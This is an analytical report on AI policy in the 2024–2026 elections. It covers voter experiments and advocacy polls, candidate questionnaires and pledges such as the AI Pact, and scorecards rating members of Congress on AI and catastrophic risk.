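In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues used a conjoint experiment with 6,000 respondents to study opinions of AI, not of candidates. Effects on prices as well as jobs may drive support for AI or a backlash against it, and they saw signs of a growing partisan divide in the United States. A candidate who talks only about lost jobs may therefore miss part of what voters care about.

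*Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?* (Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues, 2024) did test candidates, showing each respondent in ten countries excerpts from a speech in which a candidate promised to protect workers from one of three threats: offshoring, changes in what consumers buy, or automation and AI. Some versions added populist language, and some added ethno-nationalist language as well. Support for protecting workers was lower when the threat was technology than when it was either of the others. But all the versions appealed to workers who felt vulnerable to technology, so a candidate who promises to protect workers from AI might win over a minority even if the promise does little for most voters.

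### Speeches and advertisements

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues ran an experiment in October and early November 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). They tested how people reacted to an invented politician's statement about AI and automation. In one version the politician promised growth and new jobs, in another the politician warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, and a third version combined the two. A control group read no statement.

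In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the mixed one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But none of the statements made people more willing to act, which Battiston and colleagues measured by asking whether they would sign a petition on the subject. In the control group, 45% said yes. The optimistic and mixed statements each lowered this by about 3 points, and the pessimistic one made no significant difference.

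About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% signed when they got the link at the end of the survey. The gap may be smaller for votes, because someone who is already voting can switch candidates without the extra effort that signing takes. The petition result is still a good reason to distrust polls in which people say a candidate's position would change their vote.

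The effects on policy opinions also faded. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, they found no remaining differences between the groups. One speech about AI in August may therefore not help a candidate in November. But the statements were about jobs, and the study was done well before the cyber incidents of 2026, so warnings about losing control of AI might work differently now.

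Campaigns run similar experiments on their ads, showing an ad to one random group of people and something unrelated to another, then asking both whom they support. Blue Rose Research combined tests of more than 1,000 social media videos from January 2025 to March 2026 and found that populist videos about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. The example it gave promised a new job to anyone who lost one to AI, along with guaranteed healthcare and housing, all paid for by the corporations and billionaires who profit from AI. Much of the appeal could come from those benefits, which many voters would like whatever they thought of AI.

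In experiments during one election cycle, Swayable, a company that sells ad tests to Democratic and progressive campaigns, found that the average political ad raised support for Democrats by about 1 percentage point and the best ads raised it by more than 5. Participants had to watch the ad and answered soon afterward, usually without seeing the other side's reply, so effects on an actual vote weeks later are presumably smaller.

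In late October 2026, Democrats spent $4 million on AI-themed ads in four competitive House races, according to *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026). Curi called this a test of the power of AI anxiety, but nobody can separate the ads' effect from that of anger over prices or the Iran war, because there was no comparable group of voters who were kept from seeing the ads.

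### What advocates' polls ask

Advocacy groups commission many of the polls that connect AI policy to elections. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) reports surveys of 2,830 likely voters in ten closely contested House districts and 3,969 in eight states, most of them with competitive Senate races. In both surveys, 81% wanted "guardrails" on AI, while 8% in the districts and 6% in the states wanted no regulation. The institute works to build support for public oversight of AI because it fears catastrophe from superintelligence. It asked respondents to choose between guardrails and no regulation, a position few candidates take. The results show that a candidate would be unwise to oppose all rules, but not that she would gain votes by supporting any particular rule.

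Support is lower when the question mentions a downside. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of about 500 likely voters in each state by Inquire, the firm of Republican pollster Rob Schmidt. In both states, 67% said the country should pass "reasonable" safety measures even if it was not always first in the AI race, while about a quarter preferred fewer rules and more innovation. The word "reasonable" surely raised support, since few people would oppose measures described that way. But *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April poll in which a majority also supported stricter regulation when told that the United States might lose its lead.

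In Inquire's poll, more than 70% of voters in each state also said that they would be more likely to back a Senate candidate who supported AI safety measures. That is far higher than Buchanan's 1%, but the two figures measure different things. Most of Inquire's 70% were probably saying that they liked the policy, which they could do without giving up their usual party. Many must already have supported a candidate who agreed with them. In its memo, Inquire warned that candidates who opposed safety measures risked a "political backlash", but it didn't say who had paid for the poll.

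Polls about a bill have a similar weakness. In 2025 Congress considered a budget bill that would have blocked state AI laws. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* found that the ban made 52% of voters less likely to support the bill and 15% more likely. Common Sense Media was leading a coalition against the ban. The result suggests that the ban was unpopular, but a voter gives up nothing by opposing a bill, whereas if she votes against her party's candidate, she gives up everything else she wanted from him.

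Polls have also found majorities against building superintelligence. In September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress surveyed more than 1,300 likely voters on a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported the plan and 25% opposed it. Later that month, 58% of 1,000 registered voters surveyed by the communications firm Bryson Gillette opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

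The first poll combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so it can't show how many people wanted both. The polls may also have concerned different technologies. Bryson Gillette defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would also ban systems that only match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Some voters who oppose superintelligent AI might accept systems that only match human abilities. Neither poll showed how many voters would leave their party's candidate over the issue.

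### Voters who follow their party

A voter who learns that her party's candidate disagrees with her about AI can switch candidates or change her opinion. For *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz studied surveys that had been repeated with the same people. When a policy became prominent in a campaign, few voters switched to the candidate who already agreed with them. More often, they learned their own candidate's position and adopted it. In 2000, for example, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security taxes, and supporters who learned of his plan tended to adopt his position.

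A voter's opinion of AI policy can change. In the switching model, if she adopts her candidate's view, the gap *d* closes and she has no reason to switch. A poll taken before the parties take sides may therefore overstate how many voters a position can win.

Some voters may be adopting their leaders' views on AI. *Poll* (2026), a news report from May on divisions among Republicans, compared Trump voters who identified with his MAGA movement with those who didn't. The MAGA group split evenly, at 42% each, between making AI safe and developing it as fast as possible to beat China. In the other group, 54% chose safety. This difference would be expected if Trump's most loyal supporters had adopted his views on AI. But they may already have cared more about beating China, and one poll cannot show which came first.

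Preemption is a better test because Republican leaders pushed for it through much of 2025. Common Sense Media's poll that year found that Republicans opposed a ban on state AI laws by 50% to 31%. In November, the Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* found that Trump voters opposed preemption by 43% to 25%. The polls asked different questions of different groups of voters, and both sponsors opposed preemption, but neither poll gives any sign that Republicans were following their leaders.

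The results of Toscano and Stone's experiment a month later were less clear. Trump voters nationally were about neutral toward candidates who supported limits on state AI laws, but those in Democratic states liked Republicans who did. Some may have been following Trump, who signed an order against such laws that December, or they may have favored less regulation, as Toscano and Stone suspected.

Democratic leaders had not given their voters a position on preemption to follow at the time. Their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, avoided taking a position in November 2025, according to Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group campaigning against preemption. Its poll found that 70% of Democratic voters wanted the party's congressional leaders to oppose preemption and 15% wanted them to support it.

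Party positions remained unclear in 2026. ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) described Trump as at odds with many in his own party, and Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) found likely Democratic presidential candidates avoiding Sanders's proposal. Polls also differed on which party voters trusted more on AI. In September, a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small advantage on handling AI (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats.

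Broad support for AI rules may therefore depend partly on the parties not having taken clear sides. In the Data for Progress poll, 63% of Republicans supported a pause and a ban that two of the most progressive members of Congress had proposed. Common Dreams did not report the poll's wording, so it is unclear whether respondents knew the sponsors. Lenz's findings suggest that if Democratic candidates adopted the proposal as a party promise and Trump attacked it, many of those Republicans would change their minds about the pause before they changed their vote.

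## Questionnaires, pledges and voter guides

Advocacy groups and newspapers asked candidates about AI before the 2024 and 2026 elections, but several of the best-known politicians did not reply, and most of the questions concerned children, jobs, data centers or state laws. In August 2026 Axios asked nearly 20 likely Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported Bernie Sanders's call for AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control", and only one answered directly.

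### How a questionnaire works

The group that writes a candidate questionnaire decides which subjects the candidates have to address. It sends everyone in a race the same questions, sets a deadline and follows up with people who don't reply. It then publishes the answers, uses them to choose whom to endorse, or both. Citizens Union (2026), a civic group in New York, asked candidates in state legislative primaries to reply by March 27, required an interview as part of its evaluation, and planned to print the answers in a voters' directory. ACLU-D.C. (2026), a civil liberties group in Washington, publishes answers unedited and doesn't endorse candidates.

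Candidates sign a pledge instead of answering questions, so they have less room to be vague but can't explain a reservation. ACS CAN, the American Cancer Society's lobbying arm, invites candidates for federal office to promise support for annual increases in cancer research funding, among other policies. A voter guide may collect candidates' answers or simply suggest questions for voters to ask.

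Many general questionnaires leave AI out. Citizens Count, a New Hampshire group, contacts every candidate for state and federal office by mail, email and phone. Its *2026 Federal Candidate Survey* (2026) had 34 questions for congressional candidates, which covered the Keystone XL pipeline and a century-old shipping law, but not AI. Citizens Count chooses its questions partly from suggestions by its online community, so it can easily miss a subject that few voters put first. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, runs a survey called *Candidate Connection*. Candidates who respond need only say who they are and which areas of policy they are passionate about, so they can leave out AI if they would rather not discuss it.

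### The Center for AI Policy in 2024

The Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for AI safety laws, started by checking campaign websites in late August 2024. It covered the presidential and vice-presidential nominees and 26 Senate candidates in 13 states. Its *Campaign AI Scorecard* (2024) gave a red light to websites that did not mention AI, yellow to those that mentioned it without a specific proposal, and green to those with at least one specific proposal.

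The group did not judge the proposals, so a candidate who wanted to repeal every AI rule would have got the same green light as one who wanted mandatory testing. Voters therefore couldn't use the colors to choose a candidate, but they could use them to find candidates to question, and the group encouraged them to call or email those with red lights.

The Center for AI Policy also sent some federal candidates a questionnaire that year, as a small pilot. It then endorsed Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, and Caroline Gleich, a Democrat running for the Senate in Utah, in *Congressional Endorsements for Election 2024* (2024). In the answer it quoted, Kean called for minimum cybersecurity standards, such as encryption and regular audits, to protect companies from Chinese hackers. Gleich said she would vigorously oversee AI development. Voters can't tell from either statement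 whether the candidate would make companies test frontier models before release.

The center did not say how many campaigns it asked. Two endorsements could mean that almost everyone ignored the questionnaire, or that many replied and only two gave answers the center liked.

### A questionnaire tied to campaign money

In February 2026 the advocacy group Public First Action announced a questionnaire for candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and state attorney general. According to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*, the questionnaire covered transparency, child protection, effects on workers, national security risks, whistleblower protection, and how to divide authority over AI between federal and state governments. Several of these topics bear on frontier AI. For example, employees may be the first to learn that a company has hidden a dangerous incident, so a promise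 to protect whistleblowers is partly a promise about incident reporting.

Public First Action has ties to three political action committees, so candidates could expect campaign spending in their favor if they answered its questionnaire well. The group probably didn't require a reply before supporting a candidate, since it was already running an ad in support of two of Senator Marsha Blackburn's bills the week it announced the questionnaire. When CNBC counted, the group had backed candidates in 11 races, and all of them had won except Alex Bores, who lost a House primary in New York.

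Axios did not mention any plan to publish the answers. If the group keeps them private, voters will learn which candidates it supports but not what those candidates told it. They will have to trust that the group shares their goals, which is harder when one of its backers is Anthropic, an AI company.

### The AI Pact

The AI Pact is a public pledge with five promises. Signers promise to advocate mandatory safety reviews for AI models, support an "AI dividend" for workers, and ensure that consumers and companies can sue over harm that models cause. They also promise to support bans on tax breaks, backroom deals and excessive energy use for data centers. An offshoot of a campaign against money in politics runs the pact, and a progressive political action committee pays for it. Daniel Lobo-Lewis, one of the founders, said they drew up the promises by talking to AI safety groups and other organizations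 working on AI laws.

Wired reported in late August 2026 that more than 15 candidates had signed the pact (*Candidates Are Signing a Pact Promising Action on Data Centers*, 2026). That was a small number, given that all 435 House seats, about a third of the Senate and many governorships were on the ballot. All the signers were Democrats except Dan Osborn, an independent running for the Senate in Nebraska, though Lobo-Lewis said Republicans were welcome. Some, such as Representative Justin Pearson of Tennessee and Will Lawrence in Michigan, had already built their campaigns around opposition to data centers or large technology companies, so the pact probably put their views on record more than it changed them.

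The founders deliberately kept the wording mild. Lobo-Lewis called the promises a "floor", meant to be acceptable to candidates with close ties to labor unions, some of which want the construction jobs that data centers bring. The pact therefore doesn't commit anyone to stopping data center construction. When Wired asked Osborn about a moratorium, he first mentioned the jobs and then said a time-out "doesn't seem like a horrible thing". A voter could cite that remark as support for a moratorium, but Osborn could later vote against one without contradicting himself.

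The promise on safety reviews is firmer, because the word "mandatory" rules out the voluntary review that the White House was preparing. But a signer promises only to advocate such reviews, so she could keep her word by giving one speech. She also hasn't said who should do the reviews, which models they should cover, or whether a bad result should block a release. Two signers could vote on opposite sides of the same testing bill and both claim to have kept the promise.

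### Questions for voters to ask

The Center for Humane Technology's *Voter Guide*, written for the 2026 midterms, lists five questions for voters to ask candidates. They cover communities' say over AI and data centers, regulation, job loss, companies' responsibility for harmful products, and children's use of chatbots. The guide describes green, yellow and red answers to each question. Green means the candidate understands the problem, has solutions and signals that she is "centering the public interest". Yellow means she knows of the problem but may not understand solutions, and red means she dismisses the problem and may be repeating the industry's arguments.

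Voters can ask these questions at a town hall without waiting for an organization to collect replies. The Center for Humane Technology also warns that a mayoral candidate may know less about federal regulation than a Senate candidate, which is a sensible reason not to grade them by the same standard.

The colors are less neutral than the Center for AI Policy's. A candidate who has studied the subject and thinks new rules would do more harm than good could easily get a red. Green depends partly on tone, which candidates can learn from the same organization's companion guide, written to help campaigns shape and present their positions on the same challenges. The five subjects don't include the loss of control over frontier AI, so a voter who fears that most would have to ask about it separately.

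### The Texas Senate primaries

Newspapers have less of a stake in the answers than advocacy groups do. Before the Texas primaries of March 2026, The Texas Tribune (2026) sent questionnaires to the leading Senate candidates in both parties. In one question, the newspaper noted that Senator Ted Cruz and other Republicans wanted to bar states from regulating AI, and asked, "Should the federal government preempt states from regulating AI?"

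The three leading Republicans, Senator John Cornyn, Attorney General Ken Paxton and Representative Wesley Hunt, did not reply despite repeated requests. The newspaper filled in what it could from their records. Cornyn had taken no public position on preemption, but he had voted to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That vote is weak evidence of his own view, because the Senate removed the ban by 99 to 1. Reporters found no comments on preemption from Hunt or Paxton, though Paxton had investigated AI chatbot platforms as attorney general. The newspaper reissued the survey for the May runoff between Cornyn and Paxton, again noting that neither had replied before March.

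Both leading Democrats answered. Representative Jasmine Crockett wanted federal rules as a minimum and said states should keep the power to go further, The Texas Tribune reported. James Talarico, a state legislator, began his answer with "No". Both opposed preemption, so their answers gave Democratic voters who cared about it no reason to prefer either candidate. Talarico wrote about children online and surveillance at work, and Crockett wrote about consumers, workers and deepfakes, but neither mentioned frontier AI.

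### How to answer without committing

A candidate who wants to reply to the Tribune's question without losing anyone's vote might write, "We need strong national standards that protect our kids and keep America ahead of China, and I will always respect the role of the states."

She could vote almost any way without breaking this promise, even though it sounds like a position. She could support a bill that set a weak national standard and canceled every state AI law, calling it the national standard she promised and saying that states still had a role in prosecuting fraud. She could also support a bill that set a minimum standard and let states go further, or vote against both bills because their standards weren't strong enough.

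Crockett's answer is better because it rules something out. If she later voted for a bill that stopped states from going beyond federal rules, anyone could cite her answer to show that she had changed her position. A useful test of any reply is whether a vote could contradict it, because a reply compatible with every vote doesn't commit the candidate to anything.

Candidates can also answer an easier question than the one they were asked. The Tribune asked the two Democrats whether they would support banning members of Congress from trading individual stocks. Talarico said he would vote for a ban. Crockett said she opposed "all forms of insider trading", a position compatible with letting members trade stocks. A candidate asked about mandatory AI testing could similarly say only that they oppose dangerous AI.

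The replies to Axios in August included several examples of this. The teams of Senators Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker cited a bill on data centers' energy costs. Senator Chris Murphy's office sent a link to his post about a trip to Silicon Valley. Representative Ro Khanna said that AI should follow principles set out by Pope Leo. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her bill for a data center moratorium but declined to comment on halting the technology. Axios had also asked about data centers, so some of these politicians answered one of its questions, but not the one about frontier AI.

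Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest to engaging with a pause. "A pause is fine — but then what?" he asked, before turning to energy infrastructure. The objection is fair, because a pause achieves little if companies just wait it out. But voters can't tell from his answer whether he would sign a law imposing a pause.

A better question on preemption would make the candidate choose between things she might want. One example is "Would you vote for a bill that required independent testing of frontier models but stopped states from adding their own requirements?" Supporters of AI safety disagreed about this trade in 2026, so voters would learn something from either answer. A candidate might reasonably refuse to answer before seeing a bill's text, but she could still say which parts would decide her vote.

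### Questions about superintelligence and a pause

Groups that want to stop superintelligence from being developed have mostly sought signatures from sitting politicians or the public. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI has recruited members of Parliament to support binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and to treat superintelligence as a security risk. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* credits the group with two debates in the House of Lords and a cross-party amendment put forward in the Commons in March 2026. The analysis compares ControlAI's recruiting with that of eight other British campaigns, and concludes that further funding for the group would be among the most cost-effective options for people who take the risk of extinction seriously.

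Canadian members of Parliament and senators from several parties have signed a stronger text, which calls on Canada to negotiate an international agreement, with verification, to prohibit superintelligence, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. The signers already hold their seats, so their signatures aren't election promises, but voters can ask the members of Parliament at the next election what they did to pursue such an agreement.

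Some statements commit their signers to very little. People who sign the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which opposes a race to superintelligence, agree with "the spirit" of its principles. A legislator who signed it could still object to the wording of every bill.

Voters have also begun to organize around AI. In Britain, the AI Safety Voter Alliance's *Founding Statement* holds that nobody should develop or deploy a frontier system without proven safety measures and independent evaluation. In the United States, Humans in Control (2026) wants an international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. It plans to send volunteers to events in the next presidential primaries to ask candidates of both parties what they would do about AI, including systems too powerful to control. It expects this to work best in competitive primaries, where candidates are still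 forming their positions. The Axios replies suggest that the volunteers will need follow-up questions.

An older attempt shows how easily candidates can ignore a pledge. Before the 2024 presidential election, candidates could have promised not to misuse AI in their own campaigns without any new law, but none had done so when GZERO Media's *I pledge allegiance against AI* was published.

### What silence means

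A candidate's failure to reply is evidence of opposition to a policy only if the policy's opponents are more likely than its supporters to stay silent.

Suppose 100 candidates support mandatory testing and 100 oppose it. If 40 supporters and 60 opponents ignore a questionnaire, a silent candidate has a 60% chance of being an opponent, only slightly higher than the 50% chance for any candidate. If 20 supporters and 80 opponents ignore it, the chance rises to 80%.

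The Texas Republicans' silence is close to the first case, or weaker. The Tribune's questionnaire also covered health insurance, Ukraine, immigration and other subjects, and the three men ignored all of it. They hadn't taken part in a debate either, so their silence probably reflected caution in a hard primary and had little to do with AI. Paxton took a position on AI in August, when data centers had become a major campaign issue, by releasing a plan that would make data centers legally liable for chatbots that undermine children's safety. In Washington, no candidate for chair of the city council filled out the ACLU-D.C. questionnaire in 2026, so silence there couldn't help voters choose among them.

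Prominent politicians have less need for the publicity of replying. Roughly half of the likely presidential candidates did not respond to Axios, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg. Newsom had signed AI safety laws as governor of California, so his silence on a pause does not show that he opposes regulating AI. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, guessed that some were waiting for the midterm results before choosing a position.

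Candidates who want voters to know their views on AI publish them without waiting for a questionnaire. Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026* (2026) describes a plan Bores released in February that covered the safety of frontier models. When one candidate in a race has published such a plan, voters and reporters have presumably asked the others about it, so their silence is more informative.

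### An Australian test

Australia's May 2025 election is a rare case in which parties' silence can be compared with what they later did. The campaign group Australians for AI Safety asked parties and candidates about two policies: an independent AI Safety Institute to test frontier models, and an AI Act with mandatory rules for high-risk and general-purpose AI. Good Ancestors, the charity that coordinated the campaign, explained in *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign* that voters could use its website to email local candidates who hadn't stated a position.

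The Greens, three small parties and some independents backed both policies, while the Libertarian Party generally opposed them as "government schemes". The governing Labor Party and the conservative Coalition, the two sides that could form a government, had no clear position. During the campaign, Journal of Cyber Policy's *The $600 Billion Question* reported that neither had announced one. According to Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Coalition eventually sent a reply that accused Labor of failing to act. The reply didn't say whether the Coalition supported either policy.

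In Human Rights Watch's *Australia 2025 Election Questionnaire* (2025), the Coalition said clearly that it had no plans for a Human Rights Act, as did Labor. So its vagueness about an AI Act was not part of a general refusal to answer advocacy groups.

Cyber Daily's *Reactions to Labor's National AI Plan mixed* reports that the plan, released after the election, included a safety institute, and *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026) reports that it rejected a standalone AI Act. A voter who had taken Labor's silence as opposition to both policies would have been right about the Act but wrong about the institute.

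The Coalition welcomed the absence of an AI Act. *Tim Ayres' Early Christmas Present for the Unions*, a press release on its member Alex Hawke's website, said the Coalition had warned for months that such an act would hold back productivity. The Coalition had leaned the same way before the election. In *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds wrote for the Coalition members of a Senate committee that they did not necessarily oppose an AI Act but that rules for the whole economy should be a last resort. Voters could learn more from that report than from the Coalition's reply to the questionnaire, which is a good reason to check what politicians have done as well as ask what they will do.

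The questionnaire still gave voters information they might not have found themselves. Tens of thousands of Australians used it to look up candidates' policies, according to Good Ancestors' *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts*. That figure comes from the organizers and doesn't show how many people changed their vote.

### Getting more candidates to reply

Candidates have more reason to answer a group that can bring them voters. Stand With Crypto (2025), which campaigns for cryptocurrency, sent a questionnaire to federal and state candidates in November 2025. It covered rights to own digital assets, mining, consumer protection and whether the candidates had ever used cryptocurrency. The group grades politicians from A for strong support to F for strong opposition, based partly on their answers. It planned to use the results to decide how to mobilize its 2.6 million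 registered supporters in close races. A candidate in such a race can't be sure how many of those supporters will vote on cryptocurrency alone, though it may be only a few.

European voting advice tools solve the problem differently. The organizers of Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and the Dutch StemWijzer give every party the same list of short policy statements. In Wahl-O-Mat, a party can agree, disagree or stay neutral, and can explain its choice. Voters respond to the same statements and see which parties match them best. A party that refused to take part would lose a chance to appear in results that many people see.

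A fixed statement such as "Companies should need government approval to release frontier AI models" would stop a party from replying with a paragraph about innovation and safety, though the party could still choose neutral. But one statement has little effect on how well a party matches a voter. In a voter guide with 38 equally weighted statements, a disagreement between the voter and the party on AI lowers the match by 1/38, or about 2.6 percentage points. If the voter gives AI double weight, it lowers the match by 2/39, or about 5.1 points. A voter who cares mainly about AI would do better to look up the parties' answers to that statement.

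The format also suits Europe better than the United States. European parties usually vote together in parliament, so a party's answer is a good guide to how its members will vote. An American tool would have to get answers from hundreds of individual candidates, who can ignore it, as the Texas Republicans ignored the Tribune.

Tools like these can help voters choose, at least in an experiment. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an AI voter guide that was built from Ballotpedia's data during the 2024 election and tested on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Those who used the guide chose candidates closer to their own policy views than a comparison group did. They also said that they were more likely to vote and felt less hostile toward the other party. However, people who say they will vote don't always do so, and the trial covered policy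 in general, not AI. Such a guide also depends on what candidates have made public, so it can't help voters compare them on testing frontier models if the candidates have said nothing about it.

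## Scoring politicians from their public record

If politicians never answer a questionnaire, voters can still learn something from what they have said, sponsored and voted for. In 2026 journalists, a consultancy and two independent writers turned such records into scores on AI. The scores put Democrats and Republicans far apart on data centers and on AI in general, but closer together on the dangers of frontier AI. They are much less useful for predicting how anyone would vote on a testing law.

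### From a record to a score

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a senator supports mandatory testing of frontier models. She collects the senator's speeches, posts, bills and votes, then applies a rubric, which is a set of written rules for turning evidence into a score. The rubric might give two points for voting for mandatory testing and one for endorsing it in a speech. A second person should score the same evidence without seeing her result, because rules that seem clear to their author may be unclear to others.

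Votes are the best evidence, but Congress has held few on AI, and researchers can't use a near-unanimous vote to distinguish between members. For example, the House passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, by 409 to 2. Researchers therefore rely heavily on members' statements and the bills they sponsor, though a member can sponsor a bill knowing it will never reach a vote.

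In NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, Anusha Mathur, an editor at the Washington news site, sorted members of Congress into three groups. She usually classed them as critical if they had sponsored AI safeguards or made skeptical statements, and as positive if they had called for deregulation to advance AI. She classed the rest as mixed.

*What Washington Says About AGI* (Roe, 2026) used language models instead. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for every member's statements on AI, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the results. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that matches people at most mental tasks.

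In *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026), the consultancy Penta Group scored candidates in the primaries that six states held on June 2. Newsweek released its AI Policy Scorecard in late September, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). After the election, Amram's *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (2026) introduced a website that grades members of Congress on how seriously they take catastrophic risk from AI.

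| Scorer | Coverage | Evidence | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOTUS | 256 members of Congress | Statements and bills, then members' replies | Critical, mixed or positive toward AI |
| Roe | All members, but no substantial quotes from 151 | Statements found by a language model | Separate scores for awareness of AGI, concern about existential risk and focus on China |
| Penta | 161 candidates | Campaign websites, press coverage and social media | −100 ("shut it down") to +100 ("unleash the AI") |
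| Newsweek, per *Media Monitor* | 537 members | Votes, bills and statements | 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster) on five subjects |
| Amram | Both chambers | Statements, including posts on X | Letter grades |

### How far the parties differ

NOTUS found that nearly 70% of the Republicans it classified were positive toward AI, while nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15% of either party shared the other's view. This partisan split was recent. In 2024, House leaders appointed 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats to an AI task force, and all 24 backed its 85 recommendations.

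Penta found a similar gap among candidates, with Democrats averaging −31 and Republicans +34. It simulated the elections 10,000 times and predicted that the winners would average −15. That figure mostly reflects how many Democrats were likely to win. If winners scored the same as their party's average candidate, a group that was three-quarters Democratic would average about −15, and an evenly divided group would average +1.5. The simulations varied who won but not the scores, so Penta's range of −20 to −10 doesn't account for scoring errors.

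Roe found no obvious partisan split in awareness of AGI. Roe lists 21 members who appear to take AGI seriously: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent. But Roe describes nine of the ten Democrats as at least somewhat concerned about safety, compared with four of the ten Republicans, and one of those four only as "maybe" concerned. The other six Republicans mostly wanted to win the AI race. Roe's scores for members on existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity as a whole, looked mostly like noise, though most of the highest scorers were Democrats.

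These findings are compatible because NOTUS measured attitudes to AI in general, while Roe measured attention to particular possibilities. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, has said that the finish line of the AI race may be AGI. This counts as awareness of AGI in Roe's study, but someone could say it while wanting either more regulation or less.

Newsweek's scores on individual subjects also help explain the difference. On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). On national security the averages were closer, at 4.4 and 3.9. Newsweek described the parties as close on safety, jobs and regulation too.

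Its finding on regulation is hard to reconcile with the other two scorers' results. This may be partly because Penta scored its candidates before the summer's cyber incidents. In September, warnings by Anthropic insiders that AI could end humanity alarmed members of Congress, as Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. The rubrics may also have differed, and Newsweek's election article didn't give the average regulation scores that would show how close the parties were.

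Members' joint actions since then suggest that concern about frontier AI crosses party lines, though unevenly. When a House caucus on AI safety launched in November, seven of its 26 founding members were Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Republicans still held the House majority at the time, so they were underrepresented in the caucus.

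Party averages also hide disagreements within each party. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) described Democrats as torn between a friendlier approach to innovation and a populist message about workers and technology billionaires. A voter in a Democratic primary needs to know which of these each candidate prefers, and she can't learn that from the party's average.

### Whether two people would give the same score

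Some statements fit more than one category. At a House roundtable described in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, Representative Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, was optimistic that AI could cure diseases and boost the economy, but he also worried that it could have disastrous consequences if lawmakers fell behind. One person could reasonably score this as mixed and another as critical.

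Researchers can test a rubric by having two people classify the same members separately. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Here *a* is the share of members on whom the two agree, and *c* is the share on whom they would agree by chance. Suppose each calls 50 of 100 members critical, 30 mixed and 20 positive, and they agree on 80. The agreement expected by chance is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 0.38. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.38) / 0.62, or about 0.68. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. NOTUS, Roe and Penta reported no such test.

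Unlike the others, Mathur emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with their classification. Ten gave interviews and 38 more sent statements. Democrats' communications staff objected that "critical" was too simple, and about a dozen Democrats left that category. Without those changes, nearly 69% of the Democrats would have counted as critical, so the replies changed the main result by about nine points.

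Representative Dave Min of California was one of those Mathur reclassified. At the same roundtable as Frost, he had said that without proper planning for AI, "I fear that we're going to have a revolution on our hands." After Mathur's email, he sent a statement in which he called AI innovation exciting and said lawmakers had to be thoughtful about safety and jobs. She changed his classification to mixed, although his statement didn't withdraw anything he had said at the roundtable.

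Asking politicians to check their own scores can correct misunderstandings, but it also lets them replace a sharp remark with a vague one, which brings back the main weakness of questionnaires. Only one Democrat classed as positive objected. The only Republican office to ask for a change wanted its member moved from mixed to very positive.

### Members with no record

NOTUS found enough material to classify fewer than half the members of Congress. Its percentages therefore describe members who talk about AI, and those who don't may well have weaker or different views. About 80 of the 134 Democrats it classified were critical. Congress had roughly 260 Democrats at the time, so even if every classification was right, the share of all congressional Democrats who were critical could have been anywhere from 31% to 79%.

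A scorecard that covers everyone, as Newsweek's does, needs a rule for members who have said almost nothing. Giving them the middle score would make silence look like moderation. It is better to leave the score blank or show how strong the evidence is. OpenPolicy AI, a website that rates senators against five international principles for AI, shows the strength of its evidence as a confidence percentage. Its *All Politicians* page gives John Thune, the Republican Senate leader, a score of 100% with only 60% confidence.

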